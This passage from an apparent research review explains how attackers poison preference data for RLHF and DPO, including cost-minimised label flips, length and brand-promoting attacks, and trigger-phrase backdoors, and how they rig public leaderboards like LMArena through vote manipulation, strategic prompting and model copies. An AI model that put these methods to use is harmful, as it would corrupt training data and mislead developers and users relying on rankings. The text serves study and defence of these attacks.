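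BeaverTails' labeling process also makes flipping comparisons harder. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and the ranking rules always placed safe answers above unsafe ones. To rank a harmful answer above a harmless one, an annotator would have had to dispute the safety mark, and the research team re-examined every comparison with a disputed mark. A quality-control department also checked the annotations. False rankings between two unsafe answers would have been easier to get past these checks, since annotators agreed on harmlessness in only 61% of cases.

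The number of people who label the same pair also matters. In the smaller BeaverTails release, only one crowdworker annotated each answer, so nobody could outvote a false label. The larger release averaged 3.34 annotations per answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five judgements per comparison, averaged the three that agreed most, and excluded comparisons where even those three were far apart. With five judgements, a single false one that differs from the rest has no effect on the result.

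Asking honest annotators to confirm their choices could expose labels that malware later changed, but they may miss many of the changes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and in many of the other cases they gave reasons for preferring the rejected answer. The page showed only one answer, so participants might catch more swaps if they saw both.

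### The fewest flips that reproduce an attack

The numbers of flipped labels in these experiments are upper limits on what an attacker needs, since a better choice of flips might achieve the same result with fewer. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* calculates how many fewer flips an attacker could use and still produce the same reward model.

Suppose a linear reward model has one feature, and the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one on that feature by 1, 1 and 2 in three comparisons. Flipping the first two labels changes the label-weighted sum of these differences by 2, and so does flipping only the third. Training depends on the labels only through this sum, so both attacks produce the same reward model, but the second needs one flip instead of two.

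In general, let d be the list of label changes in the original attack, and let Φ be a table with one column per comparison, which holds the difference between the two answers' features. The attacker looks for a cheaper list z by solving

minimise Σ |zᵢ| subject to Φz = Φd,

with every label staying between 0 and 1. Standard software can solve this even for large datasets.

The paper also derives a lower bound on the cost. It splits d into a part p that affects the weighted sums and a remainder that has no effect on them. No equivalent attack can cost less than

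Σ pᵢ² / max |pᵢ|.

In the example, d is (1, 1, 0) and p is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), so the lower bound is exactly 1, and the single flip is the best possible. There is also an upper bound, but it is less useful. When each comparison has a single label, it generally equals the number of flips in the original attack, so the theory alone doesn't guarantee that fewer flips will suffice.

These results assume that labels can take any probability, that the features stay fixed, that the attacker knows the whole dataset and the features, and that the operator trains the model to its exact optimum. When the features are fixed, adding more of them to the reward model can never make the attack easier, because the attacker has more sums to match. If training also changes the features, the attacker may in the worst case have to match only one sum, which can be far easier. The paper calls this case conservative,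 since real training may never arrive at the features it requires.

The fixed-feature result is compatible with the finding that the neural scorer of reviews was easier to attack than the linear one. The theory concerns how much manipulation it takes to reproduce an entire reward function, while Wu and colleagues only wanted to raise one item. A flexible model can raise one item's score while leaving most other scores unchanged. It also learns its own features, so the fixed-feature result doesn't apply to it.

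In tests on random data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Rounding the solution to whole flips distorted the attack's effect on predicted preferences, by about a tenth of its original size when the dataset was large and each comparison had one label.

The paper then took the attack from *RLHFPoison* that makes a language model write longer answers and reduced the share of flipped labels, starting from 5%. The experimenters trained three language models with DPO on each dataset. The last two columns show how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

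| Dataset | Model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips | Original attack | Reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B | 18 | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Llama-2-7B | 39 | 30% | 108% | 87% |
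| Anthropic's comparisons | Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20% | 163% | 127% |

The reduction in flipped labels grows with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features, the method gave no reduction. The largest reduction was only from 5% of labels flipped to about 3.5%.

The reduced attack was sometimes weaker than the original. For Phi-3.5-mini on Anthropic's comparisons, it used 30% fewer flips and had half the effect. An attacker could also get that reduction by leaving out 30% of the original flips, but the published comparison doesn't include the original method with fewer flips, so it's hard to say how much the optimisation achieved beyond making the attack smaller. On PKU-SafeRLHF the effect was better preserved, and for Llama-2-13B it grew, which the theory gives no reason to expect.

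The lower bound also doesn't give the number of flips needed to promote a single answer, because the attacker can aim for whichever reward model ranks that answer first with the fewest flips. The method starts from one reward model, already chosen by some other attack, and doesn't search the alternatives.

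## Effects on language models trained from poisoned preferences

Chatbot users never see a reward model's scores, so a promoted answer reaches them only if the language model trained on those scores starts to write it. Whether it does depends on how much the attack raises the answer's score and how likely the language model was to write the answer before that training.

### Two routes from comparisons to behaviour

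In RLHF, the developer trains a reward model R on the comparisons and then adjusts the language model to maximise the average of

R(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, π is the language model in training and π₀ is a copy saved before this stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π₀, and β sets its size. Without it, *RLHFPoison* notes, the model tends to collapse into nonsense. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers from the model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

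The ideal solution to this problem has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an attack raises the target's score by m and leaves the other scores alone, the target's odds grow by a factor of exp(m/β). With β = 0.1, a rise of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which takes an answer from one chance in a thousand to 96%. But the exact wording of a long paragraph may start with a probability of one in 10⁴⁰, and then the same rise achieves nothing anyone would notice. PPO has a further limit in practice, because it can't reinforce an answer that never turns up among the samples.

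DPO comes from the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z(x) terms cancel for two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train on the comparisons. A flipped label then affects the language model without passing through a reward model.

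### Promoting a single response

Wu and colleagues also tested how their attack on the chatbot answers affected a language model trained with RLHF. They picked a target response at random. When trained without flipped labels, the model chose the target less than 1% of the time. It chose the target 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, 93.5% with 3%, and 99% with 5%.

So the promotion survived reinforcement learning. Going from 1% to 93% takes a rise in relative score of about 7.2β by the formula above, or 0.72 if β is 0.1, so a small lead over the rivals can be enough.

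This result comes from one target in one run, so the half-point difference between 1% and 3% is not meaningful. The target was also a random response, while the reward-model tests used the lowest-scoring one. The main text does not specify what "choosing" involved. Picking the target from a list of candidates is much easier than writing it out word for word, for the reason given above.

An attack on a single answer, even if completely successful, would affect only the model's response to that answer's prompt. An attacker who wants to change a chatbot's behaviour in general has to promote a property that many answers share, and most of the downstream experiments test this kind of attack.

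### Longer answers

*RLHFPoison* tested this with answer length, which matters commercially because providers charge by the token. The researchers flipped 5% of about 330,000 harmlessness comparisons, trained a reward model on the result, and used it to train LLaMA-7B with PPO. Their RankPoison method flips pairs in which the longer answer had lost, but only if the two answers had similar clean scores. They compared it with flipping pairs chosen at random from all those in which the longer answer had lost.

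| Flipped labels | Average length (tokens) | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | | 7.4% |
| Random selection | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without the filter | 116 | 82% | 16.7% |

The filter reduces the added length by about half, but it keeps the model from becoming noticeably more harmful. The attacker can apply the filter without the developer's reward model. When the experimenters used a public harmfulness classifier instead, the answers averaged 91 tokens and 8.3% of them were harmful.

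The random flips are more worrying for anyone who relies on test accuracy to catch an attack. They left the reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons at 69.9%, the same as with clean labels, but nearly doubled the share of harmful answers from the language model trained on its scores.

The poisoned reward model showed no strong bias toward long answers. It scored the longer of two test answers higher 50% of the time, compared with 42% for the clean model. The attack had only removed a preference for short answers, but PPO training with the poisoned reward model made answers 36% longer. Further PPO training made the model even more vulnerable.

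The same method, used to flip 5% of the labels towards answers with more exclamation marks, raised the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers from 1.7% to 76%. Restricting an attack to some prompts was harder. When the experimenters flipped only comparisons whose prompts contained the word "How", answers became longer for 70% of "How" questions, but also for 54% of the others.

RankPoison needs access to the whole dataset, which a single annotator wouldn't have. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider an attacker who would have that access because they control the software that developers download to run RLHF. The tampered platform uses a classifier to find comparisons on a chosen topic and flips them before training. With hate speech as the topic, flipping every comparison it found lowered the accuracy of a reward model based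 on DistilBERT from 65.7% to 59.1%, and of one based on the smallest GPT-2 from 66.7% to 63.4%. A developer would probably notice the first drop, but might more easily mistake the second for an unlucky training run.

### Brands and opinions

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model mention a chosen name in a chosen tone, such as praise for Coca Cola or criticism of Pfizer. They injected new comparisons without flipping any existing ones. They had another language model rewrite preferred answers from the dataset to mention the name. Some injected comparisons ranked the rewritten answer above an answer that people had rejected, and others ranked it above a version with the opposite sentiment. A third type ranked the rejected answer above the version with the opposite sentiment.

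They added 3,500 such pairs to 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences (1%) and 2,000 to 44,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons (4.6%). They also added the rewritten answers to the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning where the model learns to imitate good answers. These made up 5.1% and 2.3% of the fine-tuning data, respectively.

For reinforcement learning, the experiments used Best-of-N. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the picks. The experiments used three rounds of this, with an 11-billion-parameter language model and a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

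The poisoned reward models were as accurate as before on clean comparisons. But on average they scored the promoted answer above the one people had originally preferred in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset and the sentiment. On Anthropic's comparisons, the clean reward model did so in 22% of cases.

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six names, two sentiments and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the share of prompts with the intended mention kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds, and 18 attacks met this standard. In ten of the 12 attacks with positive sentiment, the model mentioned the name favourably for at least 95% of prompts. No negative attack reached 95%, and five ended at 3% or less.

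These figures are for the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked first out of 32, so a user who gets a single unranked answer might see the name less often. The strongest attacks also defeat themselves, because people will soon notice a chatbot that praises Shell in reply to almost every question.

The attacks' success depended heavily on how often the language model mentioned the name before reinforcement learning. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already mentioned it, in the right tone, in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, a batch of 32 answers has about an 83% chance of containing at least one such mention (1 − 0.947³²), and a reward model that strongly favours mentions will usually select it. Most answers in the data for the next round of fine-tuning therefore contain the name. If the model mentions the name in one answer out of a thousand, only 3% of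 batches contain a mention to select. An attacker who can manipulate only the comparisons would thus do best with a name that the model already mentions often.

### Choosing flips against DPO

The DPO route has attracted more theory. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies log-linear policies. In these, a fixed vector of features ψ(x, y) describes each answer, and training adjusts only the weights θ:

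π(y | x) = exp(θ · ψ(x, y)) / Σ exp(θ · ψ(x, y′)),

with the sum running over all possible answers y′. As explained earlier, a flip in such a model shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector, whatever policy training has reached so far. For comparison i the vector is vᵢ = βdᵢ, where dᵢ is the winner's features minus the loser's.

Choosing flips is therefore a sparse selection problem, which means finding a few vectors in a long list that add up to a given one. If θ* stands for the weights the attacker wants and g for the gradient of the clean loss at θ*, the problem is to

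minimise Σ xᵢ subject to Σ xᵢvᵢ = −g,

where xᵢ is 1 if the attacker flips comparison i and 0 otherwise.

An approximate solution is enough. If the chosen vectors miss −g by at most ε, the trained weights are within ε/m of θ*, where m is the smallest curvature of the loss. The paper's version of DPO includes a penalty of (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving the weights from their starting values θ₀, so m is at least λ.

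The paper also proves that the greedy method described earlier finds the right flips if all the vectors have the same length and every pair has a similarity below 1/(2K − 1), where K is the number of flips in the solution. For ten flips the limit is 0.053. Real data are well above this limit. The highest similarity was 0.81 among 401 random comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, and 0.26 in a set of the same size chosen to be dissimilar. The theorem therefore covers only one flip in the random set and two in the dissimilar set. In practice, the greedy method often cancelled nearly the whole gradient with about ten flips in the dissimilar set, but it made more wrong choices in the random set. Some of those mistakes probably had little effect, because two comparisons with nearly the same vector are nearly interchangeable.

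The paper also gives defenders a second certificate, alongside the one based on similarity. K flips can shift the gradient by at most √K times the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the vectors vᵢ. If the length of g exceeds this bound, no choice of K flips can produce the attacker's weights exactly.

There is little evidence on the trained policies. The experimenters retrained a policy with DPO on 50 comparisons, seven of them flipped, and the absolute changes in its answer probabilities summed to 0.224. If this is an average over prompts with two answers each, the attack shifted about 11 percentage points of probability from one answer to the other. The paper contrasts this with a distance of 0.012 between the attacked policy and the intended one, but that figure comes from other runs. In those runs, the distance hardly changed even at settings where the lattice method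 no longer found the right flips, so the choice of flips can't have mattered much to the policy.

The tests trained only the weights on features from a frozen DistilBERT, and no language model generated text. Training a neural language model also changes its features, and the vector for each flip changes with them. An attacker can calculate the vectors at θ* and make θ* a point where training could stop, but training may well stop somewhere else.

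### Is DPO harder to poison?

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) compares the two routes by how many comparisons an attacker must inject to make the trained policy match a chosen one. It assumes log-linear policies, linear rewards, and an attacker who can write a pair of answers with any difference in features.

Let D be the distance between the starting weights and the weights of the attacker's target policy. With no clean data, and ignoring the small error the attacker tolerates, an attack on DPO takes about 3.6λD² pairs. For RLHF, 3.6λ‖w‖² pairs are enough, where w is the vector of reward weights that lead to the target policy and λ is now the penalty on those weights. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO's resistance improves relative to RLHF's as the target policy gets further from the starting one.

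The penalty may explain most of this. If both routes use the same features, the formula for the ideal policy gives w = β(θ* − θ₀), so at any distance the number for RLHF is β² times the number for DPO, or a hundredth of it when β = 0.1. The same substitution turns the whole DPO loss into the reward-model loss with a penalty of λ/β² in place of λ, so DPO in this setting is RLHF with a larger penalty on the weights. The usual DPO loss has no such penalty, so the result may have little bearing on DPO as developers use it.

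Clean data weaken the comparison further, because each clean comparison lowers the minimum for DPO by one pair. With 30,000 clean comparisons and λ = 1, the minimum is above zero only if D exceeds 91. When no feature vector is longer than 1, a change of that size can shift the log-odds between two answers by up to 182, while going from 1% to 93% takes a shift of 7.2. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is informative only for distant policies or small datasets, and they did not analyse label flips.

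Experiments give no sign of a large difference between PPO and DPO. RankPoison's label flips made answers 36% longer after PPO training. The earlier DPO experiments on cost-minimised flipping started from the same selection rule and the same 5% poisoning rate, and answers became 25% to 44% longer on PKU-SafeRLHF. The comparison is rough because the models and the amount of data differed.

### Model size, mixed data and later training

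In *PoisonBench*, the widest comparison across models, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 21 language models with DPO after altering 3% of Anthropic's comparisons. In the altered comparisons, the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and the prompt ended with "What do you think?". This is a backdoor attack, although the trigger is a phrase any user might type. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned model mentioned the name after the trigger than a clean model did, averaged over the four names.

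| Family | Smaller model | Increase | Larger model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | 10.6 | 9B | 8.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7B | 66.9 | 13B | 12.0 |
| OLMo | 1B | 9.7 | 7B | 15.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B | 36.8 | 14B | 81.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B | 8.0 | 7B | 31.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B | 2.3 | 9B | 0.7 |

Larger size did not consistently protect models from poisoning. In the Qwen families, the larger models were much easier to poison, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 mentioned Tesla, Trump and Starbucks 72 to 84 points more often. In Llama-2, the larger model was harder to poison. Results also varied widely within a single model. The smaller Llama-2 mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4. With four names per model, the averages are too noisy to establish a trend with size. The largest models tested have 14 billion parameters and date from 2024, so extrapolating to current frontier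 models would be guesswork.

The effect is also hard to predict when developers mix data from many sources. If one of ten equally large datasets is 5% poisoned, the mixture is 0.5% poisoned, which is half the smallest share that Wu and colleagues or *RLHFPoison* tested on a trained language model. Fu and colleagues report a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect, which they take to mean that even a little poisoned data can change behaviour a lot. The content of the other nine datasets should matter too. Clean comparisons that reward short answers would counteract RankPoison, but clean comparisons that never mention a brand would not directly counteract an attack promoting it.

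Developers often continue training after the first round of preference learning, and there is less evidence on whether a promotion survives this. Baumgärtner and colleagues came closest to testing it by having a clean reward model re-rank the answers of their poisoned language models. After supervised fine-tuning or one round of Best-of-N, the clean reward model picked few answers with the promoted name, even though the poisoned one would have chosen them. Once most of a language model's answers contained the name, the clean reward model picked them as well, because few answers lacked it. They did not train the language model on these picks, so it remains unclear whether further rounds with a clean reward model would have removed the name.

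## Adversarial votes on public model leaderboards

Anyone can vote on a public leaderboard, whereas developers choose who labels the data for a reward model. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that customers, investors and developers treat its rankings as evidence of quality, so moving up a few places can be worth money.

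### From votes to places

When a visitor to LMArena types a prompt, the site sends it to two models picked at random and shows both answers without names. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then sees which models wrote them. Researchers call each contest a battle. The operators fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and publish the ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that the fit counts each win or loss as two results and each tie as one win and one loss.

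On the Elo scale, which the leaderboard displays, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)),

where a and b are the models' scores. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 10 points means just over 51%.

Scores near the top are so close that a small change can move a model past several others. Hays and colleagues report that in early 2026 the first-placed model would beat the 20th-placed one 58% of the time. By the formula, that is a lead of about 56 points, so adjacent models in the top 20 were on average three points apart. A model that trails another by three points wins 49.6% of their battles.

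### Voting for the target

The simplest attack is to vote for the target whenever it appears. The site hides the models' names to prevent this, but models write in recognisable ways. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models and could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a particular one.

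They then simulated the attack on about 1.7 million stored votes. They counted votes separately from interactions, which include every prompt the attacker submits, even when the target model isn't one of the two that answer and the attacker doesn't vote. If each battle draws evenly from 129 models, the target appears in only 1.6% of battles.

| Starting place | Place reached | Votes | Interactions |
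|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th | 3rd | 2,367 | 144,000 |
| 5th | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th | 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

At one interaction a minute, day and night, one person would need 143 days to complete the 206,000 interactions required to cast three thousand votes. An attacker would therefore need software or many helpers, and the platform can watch for both.

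Moving the fifth-placed model from fourth to third took more votes than its other steps combined. Huang, Nasr and colleagues attribute this to the 77,509 votes that the third-placed model had already received. A wide score gap between fourth and third place seems at least as likely an explanation, because direct votes mostly raise the target's score and barely change any single rival's.

The number of votes the target already has matters more. Low-ranked models took fewer new votes to move because few people had voted on them. The fifth-placed model had 47,703 votes and the last-placed one had 2,443, so each new vote moved the last-placed model's score much further. The climb from fifth to first took 6.6% more votes than the model already had, and the climb from 129th to 125th took 16% more.

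The published vote counts are probably too low, because they seem to leave out votes cast after false alarms. The simulation assumes that the attacker wrongly recognises the target in 5% of other models' answers, which would cause a false alarm in almost 10% of battles without the target, or about six for every correct recognition. Yet the vote counts are close to 1.6% of interactions, which is how often the target would appear by chance. The mistaken votes would be spread over all the other models and largely cancel out, but they would give the platform more suspicious activity to find.

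### Voting on the target's rivals

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can also use the battles in which the target model is absent, which a direct voter ignores, because the target can rise in the ranking when its rivals fall.

The Elo update used in chess gives a simple example. After each game, a player's score changes by

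K · (o − P),

where K is the step size and o − P, as in the Bradley–Terry fit, is the result minus the chance of winning that the scores implied. Take K = 16 and three models:

| Model | Before | After a vote for C over B |
|---|---|---|
| A (the target) | 1005 | 1005 |
| B | 1010 | 999.5 |
| C | 900 | 910.5 |

The formula gives B a 65% chance of beating C. When the attacker votes for C, B loses 16 × 0.65, or about 10.5 points, and C gains the same. A passes B without taking part in the matchup, and C is still too far behind to overtake A. An honest vote for B would have raised B by only 5.5 points.

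A vote for A over B would have helped A more, closing the gap between them by 16 points. But with 129 models, A and B meet in only one of every 8,256 battles, while B appears in about one of every 65.

LMArena refits all the scores together instead of updating them after each battle, so one vote moves a well-established model much less than in this example. The refit can also change A's score, because A has battled both B and C. Min and colleagues argue informally that any new vote changes every model's score, but there are exceptions. If all models were equally strong and every pair had met equally often, the effects of B's fall and C's rise would cancel out, leaving A's score unchanged. A could still overtake B, because B's score would have dropped.

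Min and colleagues simulated both kinds of voting on about 1.7 million stored votes. The table shows how many places a model rose from its starting rank of 92nd. Here "votes" means all battles the attacker took part in, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues would call interactions. The direct voter abstained when the target was absent.

| New votes | Direct voting | Indirect voting |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
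| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 7 | 14 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

Across six target models, 20,000 votes raised the target by an average of about ten places with indirect voting and four with direct voting. When the target never appeared in a battle, indirect voting still raised it by five or six places, while direct voting had no effect. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, but the smallest number in this comparison is 5,000.

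The figures for indirect voting are for an attacker who has every stored vote and can refit the scores to find the most helpful choice. A second version of the attack uses only the published scores and the Elo update, and in this comparison it was never more than one place worse. Keeping individual votes secret would therefore have offered little protection.

These attackers knew which models they were voting on. When Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in half of the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places. They also ran a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 stored votes, in which the attacker had to recognise the models from their answers. Access to the full voting record did help in this smaller test, where indirect voting raised the targets by about five places with the record and about three with only the published scores. Direct voting by an attacker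 who always recognised the target raised it by about two places.

### The link to the Borda count

Political scientists know similar tricks from elections that use the Borda count, where each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below them. A candidate's points are therefore a count of wins, one for each time a voter prefers that candidate to another. Bradley–Terry scores also rank models by total wins if every pair has met equally often, because a model with a higher score then has more expected wins, and the fit makes each model's expected wins equal its recorded wins.

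Fleisig and colleagues therefore looked for the Borda count's known weaknesses in model leaderboards. One weakness is that a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. Suppose three voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B, so B wins by three points to two. Then A's supporters nominate C, who resembles A but is slightly worse. The three voters rank the candidates B, A, C, and the two rank them A, C, B. A gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, B gets 3 × 2 = 6, and C gets 2. A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections and where politicians and voters have successfully used both such nominations and tactical voting.

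Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation on just over 100,000 stored votes for 55 models. In strategic voting, the attacker casts false votes, including votes on the target's rivals. In strategic prompting, the attacker votes honestly but asks only questions that suit the target. In strategic nomination, the attacker enters copies of another model that tends to lose to the target but not to the target's rivals.

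| Manipulation | Most the attacker could add | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with scores recalculated after each vote | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Voting by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Prompting | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Nomination | 10 copies of a model | 15 places |
| Nomination, then prompting | Both of the above | 45 places |

These are the best results for any of the 55 models. Nomination typically raised a model by one to seven places. Combining it with prompting raised only nine models by more than ten places, so the rise of 45 is far from typical.

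Strategic voting worked more widely, lifting 23 models by more than ten places. One simple rule is to vote for the target if it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two models. This takes far less computation than recalculating the scores. It was also more effective near the top, bringing 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for recalculation. So choosing the best option for each vote separately doesn't necessarily produce the best sequence of votes.

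Both voting methods assume that the attacker can recognise the models. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on stored answers and were right more than 80% of the time for most models with public weights, but only 40% to 50% of the time for three of OpenAI's models, where guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Huang, Nasr and colleagues did much better, but they could choose the prompts, so it is evidently harder to recognise models from an ordinary user's prompts.

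### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Strategic prompting works without recognizing which model wrote an answer. Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and added votes on prompts in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 extra votes could change a ranking. Looking for false votes would not catch this attack, because a Hungarian speaker who always votes for the better answer is using the site as intended.

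However, the measured gains may be too large. The experiment added copies of stored votes and included any language with at least 20 stored votes. A model that had won most of its few Hungarian battles by luck kept winning in the copies. With new Hungarian prompts, its results would probably be closer to its real ability. The study's regression adds to this doubt, since models gained more when their best language had fewer stored votes.

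Luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though. Fleisig and colleagues repeated the test with prompts grouped by whether they involved mathematics, creativity, complexity or specialist knowledge. These categories are much broader than Hungarian, but the largest rise was still 14 places.

### Extra models and copies

Strategic nomination works only if people's preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. If they followed it, the target would win as many battles against the new model as the scores predicted, and with enough votes its score would not change. In the election above, B beats A, but A beats C 5–0 and B beats C only 3–2. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three results. Real models also have uneven strengths, so a new entrant can be an easy opponent for one model and a hard opponent for another.

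The 19th-placed model rose to fourth when ten copies of its most helpful opponent were added to the stored data. In this simulation, each copy repeated the original's results exactly. Some of those results were presumably due to luck, in which case real copies would help less.

Hays and colleagues studied a different trick, in which a company enters copies of its own model. This works even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and everyone votes honestly. Each copy gets its own votes, so the copies' scores differ by chance, and the company can advertise whichever copy ranks highest. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance.

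They prove that an extra copy of a model benefits its maker whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first in some ranking the maker cares about, provided there are enough models and enough votes per pair. A new entrant also changes the other models' scores, but the proof shows that this effect becomes small as votes accumulate.

By a rough calculation, each score on a leaderboard with 100 models and 30 votes per pair has a standard error of about six Elo points. The better of two copies of a model will therefore score, on average, 3.6 points above the model's true level. If neighbours are three points apart, as in LMArena's top 20, this raises the model by about one place.

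Some models gained much more in simulations based on LMArena's January 2026 scores, rising seven or more places with a single copy. They rose this far partly because several other models had nearly the same score. Chance may also have contributed, because the researchers appear to have drawn new random votes for each case, which moves models up and down even without copies. The benefit was larger on leaderboards for particular uses, such as coding, which had 30 or fewer votes per pair.

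In experiments by Fleisig and colleagues, the best predictor of how far strategic voting could lift a model was the number of rivals within 50 points above it.

### How few votes decide the top place

Other researchers have asked how many votes a ranking depends on, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They used influence functions to avoid refitting the scores for every possible set of votes. Removing vote n shifts the scores by approximately

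H⁻¹ · gₙ,

where H is the Hessian of the Bradley–Terry loss, as in the gradient attacks on reward models, and gₙ is the gradient of the loss on that one vote. The method ranks the votes by how much their removal would narrow the gap between two models, deletes the most influential, and refits the scores to check that the order has really changed. On about 50,000 votes this took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

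In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, it had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. It makes sense that the method selected these votes, because surprising results change the scores most. But the top two were versions of the same model released a few months apart, so the change would hardly have misled anyone choosing between companies.

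Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to flipped and added votes. They tried changing up to 5% of the votes, and the table shows how many changes were enough to replace the top model.

| Dataset | Votes | Deletions (Huang, Shen and colleagues) | Deletions (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flips | Additions |
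|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found |

The two studies agree on MT-bench but differ tenfold on WebDev Arena, which compares models at building websites. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest set of votes, so all the counts are best read as upper limits. This may contribute to the gap, as may differences in how the studies treat ties. In the second study, flipping votes took exactly half as many changes as deleting them on Vision Arena and MT-bench, as the earlier arithmetic for two items would suggest.

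MT-bench was by far the hardest to change. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because experts judged the answers and the 80 questions were carefully designed. But the dataset also contains only six models, compared with 64 in Chatbot Arena, so it is less likely to include two with nearly equal scores. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, or whether both are.

Voters can add votes but not remove them, so the results for added votes are the most relevant to an attack. Adding nine well-chosen votes would have changed the top model on Chatbot Arena, but the site decides which models a voter sees. With 64 models there are 2,016 possible pairs, so if each were equally likely, an attacker would need about 18,000 battles on average to see one particular pair nine times.

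Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a more realistic attacker, who sees random pairs one at a time and decides whether and how to vote on each. The attacker tries to move a model into or out of the top k places and uses influence functions to estimate how each vote would affect the gap at that boundary. Across seven datasets, including basketball and tennis results, this took about 74 votes on average, compared with 92 for the method of Min and colleagues. Each run ended after at most 120 pairs. The numbers are small because the attacker only had to move a model across one boundary and most of the datasets were small.

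Randomly deleting, flipping or adding 30 votes on Chatbot Arena left the overall ranking almost unchanged. A leaderboard can thus be quite stable against ordinary noise and still depend on a few particular votes.

### Counting only clear leads

Many of these changes reverse the order of two models whose scores were practically tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test, in which the lower-placed model had to overtake its rival by enough that their 95% confidence intervals (the ranges in which the true scores probably lie) no longer overlapped. This took on average 13 times as many changes.

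The totals could still be small. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, flips rose from one to 12 and deletions from two to 19. These tests used a different boundary in each dataset, so the factor of 13 does not apply directly to the top place.

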